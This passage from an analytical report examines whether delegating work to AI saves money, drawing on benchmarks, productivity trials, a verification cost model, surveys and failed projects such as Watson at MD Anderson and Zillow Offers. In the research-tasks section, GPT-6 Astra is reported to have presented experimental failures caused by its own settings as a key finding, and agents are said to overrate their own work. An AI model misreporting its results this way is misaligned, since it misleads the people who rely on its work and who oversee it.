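Real agents depart from the formula, partly because they can notice and repair mistakes. If an agent gets 95% of steps right and repairs four-fifths of its errors before they do any damage, it effectively gets 99% of steps right, and its chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, so in its July tests it added a second agent that reviewed each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. This improved the results, but experience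 with the automated judge suggests that such a reviewer misses many faults.

Errors are also correlated. An agent might understand the brief in 95% of jobs and do everything right, but misunderstand it in the other 5% and get every step wrong. It would then get 95% of steps right on average and complete 95% of jobs correctly, whether each job had five steps or a hundred. For a given average error rate, more jobs are free of errors when the errors cluster in a few of them. But those few jobs turn out much worse, because every step rests on the same misunderstanding.

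METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures how task length affects success. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, from March 2025, reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of a little under an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Models have improved greatly since then, but the gap between the two figures still matters. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would then have an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours and a 99% horizon of about seven minutes.

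On the Remote Labor Index, AI success rates did not fall as jobs took people longer, and if anything they rose slightly. The Center for AI Safety concludes that time horizons fit coding well but do not fit remote work in general. In minutes, models can finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they still cannot transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a professional may do quickly. So how long a job takes a person is a poor guide to how many of its steps are difficult for a model.

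The compounding formula could still be right. The index compares different kinds of work, and the long projects may include more of the kinds that models do well. GPT-5.5 also had only 15 successes and Opus 4.8 only 20, so there are only a handful in each group of similar length. A manager can't assume that short jobs are safe to hand over, but a longer version of the same job may still be riskier.

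### Research and other open-ended work

Epoch's tests involve far fewer tasks than the index, but the people who grade them know exactly what the job requires. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand his work to AI, and the AI failed every task. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the larger test that followed in October. Six models received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee. It got one attempt, with no human help.

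Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. Hong and colleagues regard this as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the same work from a person or sent it back. The models may also have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones, so finishing the job could take more than the remaining 35% of the effort.

One task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on how much text those models could produce so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. To correct this, someone would have had to notice the fault, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions. A company that had cut its research staff because of a benchmark score might have had nobody left to notice. In graphic design, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart so crowded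 that readers would have struggled to find the point.

Epoch published another round on 17 November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a buyer who looked only at that index would have had no reason to prefer either. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason not to let a model judge whether its own work is good enough.

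OpenAI has found similar unevenness in its own research work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff presumably give agents the tasks they expect them to complete, so the rates for all of the company's research work are probably lower.

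Models do best where they can measure their own progress. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that Fable wrote a program for a graphics chip that ran 18.71 times as fast as an already optimised version, in a contest scored on speed. An agent in such a contest can time each attempt and try again. An agent looking for a new research idea gets much less feedback. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

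### Weak tools and small budgets

Low scores can also be the testers' fault. A model may fail because it lacks suitable software, runs out of money or loses track of its earlier work, and a company that deployed it would fix such problems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an example from a test of whether an agent can work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by exploring it. The standard harness (the software that connects a model to a task) let GPT-6 Astra carry forward only its own notes, and the model scored 62.7%. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%, and the cost fell from $26,000 to $19,000.

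The first round of the Remote Labor Index limited each agent to $30 per project, which may have held down the scores. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety gave the agents over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics processor when they needed one. It also raised the budget to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% must therefore come from better tools and more money, but the center did not test how much.

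Tools are only part of the explanation, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also had the improved set-up and still failed more than nine projects in ten. Larger budgets can also make AI more expensive than the professionals, who charged $633 on average. If Fable 5 used its full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $950, plus the cost of paying a person to check which results were acceptable.

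Epoch allows only one attempt, without help, which also makes its test harder than many jobs, where a new employee can ask a question or get comments on a draft. The rule suits an organisation that wants to remove the person. An organisation that plans to keep a skilled employee in charge should test the employee and the system together, and could reasonably expect better results.

Scores are rising fast under either kind of test. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in about eight months. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and twice that share in October. Slay the Spire is a strategy game that requires a long series of linked decisions. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting they won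 at most 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for the best human players.

An average score can rise for a long time before an organisation can hand over a whole task, and then the organisation may be able to hand over several within a few months. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Leaving out such tasks lowers the average score, so the 65% somewhat understates how much of Epoch's work the models can do.

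## When checking and repair cost more than the work saved

An AI system that often falls short of the required standard can still save money if people can find its mistakes and fix them cheaply. If they can't, the organisation may spend more on checking and repair than it would have spent on doing the work by hand. The expected cost of giving one task to AI is

C = R + V + (1 − p) × c × H + (1 − p) × (1 − c) × L

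R is the cost of running the model, and V is the verification cost, the time and money spent checking whether the output is right. The third term is the cost of redoing work when the checker finds an error. It depends on how often the AI succeeds (p), the share of its errors that the checker catches (c) and what a person charges for the task (H). The last term covers errors that go undetected and take effect, and L is the average loss from one of them.

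### A $60 task

Suppose a person charges $60 to do a task. An AI run costs $2 and checking its output costs $15. The AI succeeds 80% of the time, and the checker catches 90% of its errors. When the checker catches an error, a person redoes the task for $60. In 100 tasks the AI makes 20 errors, and the checker catches 18 and misses two. Redoing 18 tasks costs $1,080, or $10.80 for each of the 100. Using the AI therefore costs $27.80 per task plus 2% of the loss from an undetected error. Before counting that loss, the AI saves $32.20 per task, so using it costs more than having a person do the task once the loss from an undetected error exceeds $1,610.

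This calculation assumes the person makes no errors. If 1% of the person's tasks contain an undetected error, the human route costs $60 plus 1% of the loss, and the break-even point doubles to $3,220. At 2%, the person would let through as many errors as the AI route does, and the AI would be cheaper however large the loss. An organisation cannot do this calculation properly without measuring its own staff's error rate.

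The table changes one input at a time and goes back to the infallible person.

| Change to the example | Cost before undetected errors | Undetected errors | Loss at which AI stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $27.80 | 2% | $1,610 |
| The run costs $4 | $29.80 | 2% | $1,510 |
| The check costs $30 | $42.80 | 2% | $860 |
| The AI succeeds 90% of the time | $22.40 | 1% | $3,760 |
| The AI succeeds 60% of the time | $38.60 | 4% | $535 |
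| The checker catches 95% of errors | $28.40 | 1% | $3,160 |
| The checker catches 50% of errors | $23.00 | 10% | $370 |

The loss from an undetected error usually matters most because it varies far more than the other inputs. It may range from nothing for a clumsy sentence in an internal memo to millions for a wrong payment instruction. The rate of undetected errors is the next most important input, and it falls by half if either the AI makes half as many mistakes or the checker misses half as many. Doubling the price of running the AI barely changes the result.

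A careless checker makes the AI look cheaper. When the checker catches only half the errors, the visible cost falls from $27.80 to $23.00, because fewer tasks go back for correction. A manager who tracks spending on AI, checking and rework would see this as an improvement. Checkers tend to catch fewer errors than their employers assume, so real projects may be closer to the bottom row than the top.

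Some work isn't worth checking. Using the AI in the example without a check costs $2 plus 20% of the loss from an error, which is the cheapest option as long as that loss is less than about $143.

AI is least worth using on tasks that are hard to check. To verify a legal opinion, a lawyer may have to read most of the cases that its author should have read, so the check costs nearly as much as the work. In the example, the AI cannot save money once a check costs more than $47.20, even if undetected errors are harmless. Checkers also tend to miss more errors in such work, especially if they spend less time on it. If a computer could check the result perfectly and at no cost, the AI would save money as long as it succeeded more than once in 30 attempts. A low success rate therefore doesn't rule out using AI. Hong found that no model met Epoch's employee standard on any task, but a model may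 still be worth using for the parts of that work that a colleague can check quickly.

The model leaves out some costs. A checker who wrongly rejects one good result in ten adds $4.80 per task. Repair may be much cheaper than starting again if one line is wrong, or more expensive if someone has to undo the AI's work first.

### The slowdown that developers did not notice

Checking and repair mostly take up people's time, which people judge badly even when it is their own. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. On average, the developers had five years' experience of their project, and the projects had over a million lines of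 code.

Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a fault, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that job. Those who could mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

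S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time without AI) − 1

and adjusted for the forecast difficulty of each job, because the jobs in the AI group happened to be slightly harder.

The developers took 19% longer with AI than without it, though they had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%. Even afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts who read a description of the trial predicted larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

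Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, but also spent time writing prompts, waiting for the model and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time. These developers were also hard to speed up, since they knew their projects well enough to do many jobs quickly by hand, and much of what they knew was not written down where a model could read it.

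The sample of 16 people is small, and the confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The developers also reported their own times. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before, so inexperience might explain the result. However, those with prior experience slowed down by a similar amount, and the others showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours. Some developers found working with AI less tiring, which is a benefit even if the work takes longer. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising to new projects or unfamiliar code, where they would expect AI to help more.

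### Later trials, and trials that found gains

The tools have improved much since then. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The trial ran into difficulty because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task times by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

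These estimates are probably too low. Many developers refused to join a study that would make them do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a saving of 6% overall but 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to help substantially. So developers seem to have some idea of where AI is useful, even if they misjudge how much time it saves.

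METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program, and METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compares two models, it does not measure the gain over working without AI. The work was also easy to check, since anyone can measure a program's speed by running it.

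Evidence from AI companies calls for similar caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. Anthropic reports that its staff now merge eight times as much code per day, from which Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that AI has more than doubled each researcher's output. This inference assumes that each line is as good as it was before 2025, which someone would have to check.

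Other trials have mostly found gains, and the largest gain came from the simplest task. In the trial described in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to build a basic web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, finished 56% faster, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). A trial of 96 Google engineers on a more complex task found a gain of about 21%, but *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) notes that the result became less statistically significant after controlling for other factors. The largest trial covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another big company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports an average gain of 26%, most of it among junior staff. Senior developers who knew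 their code gained little or nothing, much like those in METR's first trial.

Results outside ordinary programming are just as uneven. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a very small industrial trial, developers with an agent finished only three of 12 attempts within the time limit on the first day. For one task, they used all 30 minutes, while colleagues without AI needed 14 and 26. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports that AI saved product managers time on simpler design tasks, but professional designers gained only on the most complex one. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that controlled experiments have found AI speeds up professional writing and customer support.

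People's own estimates remain much higher than most of these figures. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent estimated that they worked three times as fast with AI. But the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4 and 2 times. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but might never have bothered to build it by hand. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

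AI probably saves many experienced developers time by now, so the 19% slowdown is not a reliable figure for current tools. The more lasting finding is that developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. A company that fills in the cost model from its employees' impressions may be wrong even about whether AI saves anything.

### Code that waits for a reviewer

Writing code is only one step in releasing software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but raised the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. People still do most of the later steps, which have not become much faster.

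Review is one of these steps. Another developer usually reads a change before it is merged into a company's main code. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers over time about how AI had affected six kinds of task. By the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code. On average, respondents reported spending less time on every task except reviewing.

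In a November survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of developers agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with what agents write. Just over half found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, which is the expensive case in the cost model. Reviewers seem to adapt by giving higher priority to running the code when an AI wrote it, according to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026). That often makes sense because a test can take less effort than careful reading, but it will not reveal a poor design that somebody has to fix later. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), about 90% of practitioners said they always or often verify AI code before using it, and 28% said they rewrite some of it by hand.

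The largest measurements come from Faros AI, a company that tracks the work of software teams. Its data cover 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, according to Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*. Faros AI's *AI-generated code is creating a code review burden for senior engineers* reports that as teams moved from low to high use of AI, they completed far more work, but the average time a change spent in review rose by 200% and the median by 442%. The wait for a first review rose by 157%. Osmani adds that incidents per pull request more than tripled and teams merged 31% more changes without any review.

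These figures may not reflect the effect of AI alone, since teams weren't randomly assigned to use it and those that adopted it heavily may have changed in other ways. Time in review can also include days when nobody is looking at the change, so multiplying it by a reviewer's hourly pay would exaggerate the cost of verification, although the delay has a cost too. The rise in unreviewed changes could make costs look too low, because it reduces spending on checks now but probably increases losses from undetected errors later.

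LinearB, which also measures software teams, found that 33% of AI-generated pull requests were merged within 30 days, compared with 84% of human-written ones, according to Larridin. Some of the unmerged requests may have been experiments that nobody meant to keep, but companies still paid to generate them, and reviewers may have read some of them before giving up.

### Poor work passed to colleagues

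When one person saves time by using AI, someone else sometimes has to check the work. Researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab use "workslop" to mean AI-made work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward, such as a long report without the necessary context. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* presents a survey of 1,150 US desk workers, 40% of whom had received workslop in the past month. Recipients said each case took nearly two hours to deal with. BetterUp estimates the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

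According to Fortune (2025), nearly half of workslop passed between colleagues of the same rank, while 18% of respondents received it from people who reported to them and 16% from managers. In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 53% of employees admitted to sending it at least sometimes.

The $9 million is almost certainly too high an estimate of what AI costs such a company. BetterUp researcher Alex Liebscher told AB magazine that the two hours were only about 20 minutes more than the recipient would have spent if the sender had not used AI. If the $186 covers the full two hours, the extra cost is about $32 a month per affected employee, or about $1.5 million a year for the company. The survey also relies on people's memory of time they resented spending, leaves out whatever the senders saved, and comes from a company that sells workplace training.

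Small losses of time can add up to more than the time saved if enough people receive the document. Suppose an employee saves an hour by letting AI write a report, and each colleague who reads it loses 20 minutes over it. The company gains 40 minutes if one colleague reads the report but loses 20 minutes if four do, even though the author's own output looks better than before.

A much larger Melbourne survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries also found mixed effects. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* reports that many had become more efficient, but more than a quarter said AI had increased their workload, pressure and time on mundane tasks. More than half had passed off AI-made material as their own. This makes checking harder, because a recipient who knows a colleague is careful may not look for the kinds of error a model makes.

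### What it costs to run the models

In the $60 example, the AI run is the smallest expense. That is realistic for a short question, but an agent may work for hours, call other agents and repeat failed attempts. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, so the bill grows with this activity. If the run in the example cost more than $34.20, using the AI would cost more than it saved, even if undetected errors cost nothing.

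At a few companies, the cost of running AI now rivals salaries. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). At $600 a day, 250 working days come to $150,000 a year. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* shows how quickly use is growing. OpenAI runs its own models and presumably pays less than list prices, but another company would have to pay close to them. Over the preceding six months, people also had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

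Most employers spend far less. The investor Tunguz estimates that the top 1% of companies spend $89,000 per engineer per year on AI, while the median company spends $137. Uber, which ranked teams on internal leaderboards by how much they used AI tools, spent $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month, and Techcity reports that the annual budget ran out in four months. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the founder of an American company with about 700 staff was relaxed about spending $2,000 a month on each employee because engineers there already cost $200,000 to $400,000 a year.

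The same bill is larger relative to wages where pay is lower. The research firm Gartner has forecast that developers' token costs could exceed their salaries within two years, but Slashdot's *Developer AI Token Costs Could Exceed Their Salaries in Two Years* (2026) points out that Gartner assumed a global average salary of $2,000 a month. An employer with staff in several countries could find that an agent that saves money in one office loses money in another.

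Spending more on an agent does not always get more work done. In July, METR (2026) compared agents with people at speeding up the training of a small language model. People had already found most of the easy improvements, and each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agents beat people only on small budgets, if at all. Depending on the model, people became better value once spending reached somewhere between $0 and $3,000. Agents seem to run out of the kinds of improvement they can find, after which spending more achieves little.

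Progress in that contest is fairly easy to verify because a training run takes less than two minutes, but timings vary, so METR had to average many runs. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR measured them again. Even for the best models, only about 70% of contributions were good enough for the project to accept.

Falling prices may solve part of the problem. OpenAI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability has fallen about 40-fold a year, although its own researchers' bills have kept rising because they give agents more to do. Cheaper models help most when running the model is the main expense, as with agents that work for hours on results a computer can check. In the $60 example, a free model would save $2 a task, but the company would still pay $15 for the check.

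## How much organisations spend on AI that does not deliver

Organisations pay for consultants, data preparation and failed trials before an AI system does any useful work, and the cost of a single task leaves these expenses out. Departments put an average of 12% of their budgets into AI in 2025, according to a Gartner survey of 1,303 people reported by IT-Online. About 11% of respondents did not know how much their own department had spent, so any total for the money wasted would be a guess. The well-known failure figures count organisations or projects rather than money, and each defines failure differently.

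### The 95% figure

The most famous of these figures comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA at MIT. It states that 95% of organisations were getting no return from $30–40 billion of spending on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The team interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects.

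The 95% refers to custom tools and others designed for a specific task. Of the organisations studied, 60% had evaluated such a tool, 20% had run a pilot (a limited trial before a decision on full use) and 5% had succeeded. For every 100 organisations, that gives:

| How far the organisation got | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Never evaluated such a tool | 40 |
| Evaluated one but did not pilot it | 40 |
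| Ran a pilot without success | 15 |
| Succeeded | 5 |

Critics of the 95% figure point out that only 20 of these organisations ran a pilot, and that five of those succeeded, a success rate of one in four. The other 80 were counted as failures without having run one. About four in five of the organisations that piloted a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT went on to use it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that 95% got nothing.

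A tool counted as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. Elsewhere in the report, success means use beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets. Challapally and colleagues looked for returns six months after a pilot and concede that this may be too soon for complex systems. If all 52 organisations answered, 5% is only two or three of them. Challapally and colleagues also found that tools from outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and tools built in-house about 33%. Any mix of the two would give an overall rate of at least 33%, more than one in four, so "deployment" here probably includes tools that made little difference.

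Press coverage changed the definition of success again. Fortune (2025) wrote that about 5% of pilots had achieved rapid revenue growth, a definition that excludes tools that only cut costs. Counting 95% of the $30–40 billion as the loss would also be wrong, because the organisations that never ran a pilot presumably spent little on custom tools.

Project NANDA develops technology for connecting AI agents, so it has an interest in the report's diagnosis, which attributes failure mainly to tools that do not remember or learn and recommends agents that do. Some of the interviews are still informative. A corporate lawyer's firm had paid $50,000 for a contract analysis tool, but she kept using ChatGPT for drafting because it gave better results. The vendor claimed to use the same underlying technology, so the firm had paid for a poor product built around an adequate model.

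### RAND's 80%, and ordinary software

RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, published in 2024, is the usual source for the claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate of other IT projects. RAND took the figure from earlier research and did not measure it itself, as ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* makes clear. A similar figure, 85%, comes from Gartner's 2018 prediction that this share of AI projects would deliver erroneous outcomes through 2022. People have often repeated that forecast about errors as a count of failed projects.

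RAND's own contribution was to interview 65 data scientists and engineers with at least five years' experience. It found five main causes of failure:

1. Managers misunderstand the problem that AI is supposed to solve, or explain it badly to the people building the system.
2. The organisation lacks the data to train a good model.
3. The team cares more about using the latest technology than about solving its users' problem.
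4. The organisation lacks the infrastructure to manage its data and put a finished model into use.
5. The problem is too hard for AI.

Only the fifth is a limit of the technology itself. TechSpot reports that the first was the most common, but most of these interviewees build models for a living and may notice a manager's mistakes more easily than their own.

Whether AI projects fail twice as often as other software projects depends on what counts as failure in the other projects. The Standish Group, a research firm that has tracked software projects since the 1990s, reported in 2020 that 31% succeeded, 50% were late, over budget or short of features, and 19% were cancelled or produced something nobody used. The failure rate is therefore 19% if only the last group counts as failures, or 69% if the middle group does too. AI projects could not fail at twice the higher rate, because that would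 exceed 100%. Large projects do especially badly. Bloch, Blumberg and Laartz (2012) found in *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value* that large IT projects ran 45% over budget on average and delivered 56% less value than predicted.

AI projects probably fail more often than ordinary ones. A team that builds payroll software knows from the start that a computer can do payroll, whereas an AI team often has to find out whether its task is possible. But there is no good evidence that AI projects fail twice as often.

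### Abandoned and cancelled projects

S&P Global (2025) reports that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects before putting them into use, up from 17% a year earlier. On average, companies scrapped 46% of projects after the proof of concept (a small demonstration that an idea might work) but before broad adoption. According to a later S&P Global report, the 1,006 respondents, mid-level and senior staff in North America and Europe, answered between 21 October and 25 November 2024, so the results describe companies using 2024 models.

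Abandonment is a clearer measure than "no return", but it does not show how much a company had spent or why it stopped. Most respondents still saw some benefit from generative AI, with 74% reporting a positive effect on managing costs, down from 79% the year before. However, 46% of those whose organisations had invested could not name any business goal on which it had a strongly positive effect.

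Gartner's best-known figures on this subject are forecasts. MSOE's *Why AI Projects Fail* cites Gartner's forecast that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the proof of concept by the end of 2025. In June 2025, Gartner forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak control of risks. Nobody can check the second forecast until the end of next year. Cancelling a project may be good management if the alternative is to keep paying for an agent that does not work.

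### Returns in 2026

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. Only 37% said that AI had added to their organisation's profit before interest and tax, about the same share as in 2025. Among organisations using AI, the share scaling it across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44% over the same period. Just 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of profit and called its value significant.

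Yet 80% of respondents said AI made them personally more productive. Part of the gap may exist because people overestimate how much time AI saves them. Another part exists because saved time does not reduce costs by itself. If 1,000 employees each save an hour a week, the company gains nothing financially unless it hires fewer people or gets more valuable work from its staff. A Gartner survey of 1,865 employees found that only 21% of the time AI freed up went into more innovative work (Gibson, 2026, *Three actions HR must take to realise growth from AI*).

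Gibson also reports Gartner's most quoted figure of the autumn, that 97% of organisations cannot achieve the cost savings they want through productivity alone. The headline of TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) turned this into a claim about who gets any savings from productivity. But a company that hoped to save $10 million and saved $6 million belongs to the 97%, and so might one that saved money by cancelling a supplier's contract. Gibson does not report whom Gartner asked, which makes the figure weak evidence. Gartner's findings that 38% of companies are over budget on AI and that 85% plan to spend more next year are weak evidence for the same reason.

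In January, 56% of 4,454 chief executives told the consultancy PwC that AI had brought neither lower costs nor higher revenue, TechSpot reports. In KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), however, 76% of 2,145 senior leaders said AI was delivering meaningful business value, 12 percentage points more than in the previous quarter. These results could both be true, because meaningful business value is a looser test than financial gain and can include faster reports or happier customers. The 12-point rise in three months is more likely to reflect a change in mood, or in who answered, than a sudden improvement in profits.

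Returns may also be concentrated in a minority of companies. TechInformed reports that a PwC study of 1,217 organisations found the top 20% took 74% of the returns from AI. On average, an organisation in that top fifth therefore gained about 11 times as much as one outside it. Spending on AI could pay off overall even if most buyers get very little from it.

Gartner, McKinsey, PwC and KPMG all sell advice on AI. Their figures could be biased in either direction, since poor results suggest that clients need help and good results suggest that they should keep spending. Their recommendations deserve more suspicion than their figures. For example, Tinkoff and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the high performers had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. But McKinsey helps companies redesign work, and there were only 92 high performers.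 Companies may also reorganise around AI because they have already seen it working.

*Why HR may be the bottleneck and the fix* (Stoller, 2026) describes a study based on what companies report about specific projects rather than on opinions. The AI-Driven Enterprise Institute examined nearly 17,000 AI projects at S&P 500 companies and found that 3% reported a financial result, such as lower costs or new revenue. This figure is unrelated to Gartner's 3%, and it is a poor measure of success because companies may not calculate their savings or may prefer not to publish them. The few financial gains came from narrow jobs. Domino's, for example, pays $20 to $30 a week for agents that track competitors' prices, a task for which it used to pay consultants thousands of dollars a month. That figure comes from the company that runs the agents.

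### Watson at MD Anderson

In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM on the Oncology Expert Advisor, a system that was supposed to suggest treatments after reading patients' records and the medical literature. It used IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the year before. The first agreement was worth $2.4 million. MD Anderson extended it 12 times, and IBM's fees reached $39.2 million.

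In 2016, auditors from the University of Texas System, which includes MD Anderson, examined the project. By then the hospital had paid $62.1 million to outside firms, mostly IBM and PwC, and the AI system was still not in clinical use. The auditors also found that the hospital had set some fees just below the amount that required its board's approval.

During the project, MD Anderson replaced its electronic records software. Watson worked with the old records and nobody connected it to the new ones, so even excellent advice from it would have been of little use to the hospital. IBM maintained that the project had been a success and that the hospital could have taken the system further. The auditors documented a loss of $62.1 million but did not assess the quality of Watson's advice, so their report does not establish that Watson was incapable of the task.

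### Zillow's houses

Zillow, an American property website known for its automated home price estimates, started a business called Zillow Offers in 2018. The business bought homes directly from their owners, did light repairs and resold them within months. Zillow aimed to come within about two percentage points of breaking even on each home, so it needed to predict the resale price very accurately.

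Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032. On 2 November it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had paid more for many homes than it now expected to get for them, and it reduced their value in its accounts by $304 million. Chief executive Rich Barton said that the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". The home-buying division lost $881 million before tax in 2021.

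A company can lose money in this business even if its price model is right on average, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose half of its offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. If owners accept 60% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, the company will overpay for three-quarters of the homes it buys, and its average overpayment across all purchases will be $10,000. Testing the model on all homes would miss this, because the test would include homes whose owners refused the offer.

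The model accounts for only part of the loss. The $881 million includes staff, repairs and interest, and Zillow had trouble finding enough workers to renovate the homes. The Wall Street Journal reported that managers who had fallen behind their buying targets raised offers to catch up. But competitors with their own pricing systems struggled too. Opendoor, the largest, stayed in the business and lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when the housing market weakened. Probably no model available to Zillow could have forecast prices to within a couple of percentage points in an unstable market.

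### Incapacity and other causes of loss

These losses differ in how much money a better model would have saved. At Zillow it would have saved a good part of the loss, if such a model had been possible. At MD Anderson it would have saved nothing until somebody connected the system to the new records. The lawyer with the $50,000 tool already had access to a good enough model.

Companies most often blame AI project failures on poor data quality and limited budgets (S&P Global, 2024). Gartner (2026) found that organisations with successful AI projects invest up to four times as much, relative to revenue, in foundations such as data quality, governance and staff. This spending may not have caused the success, since companies that are good at AI may also be well run in other ways.

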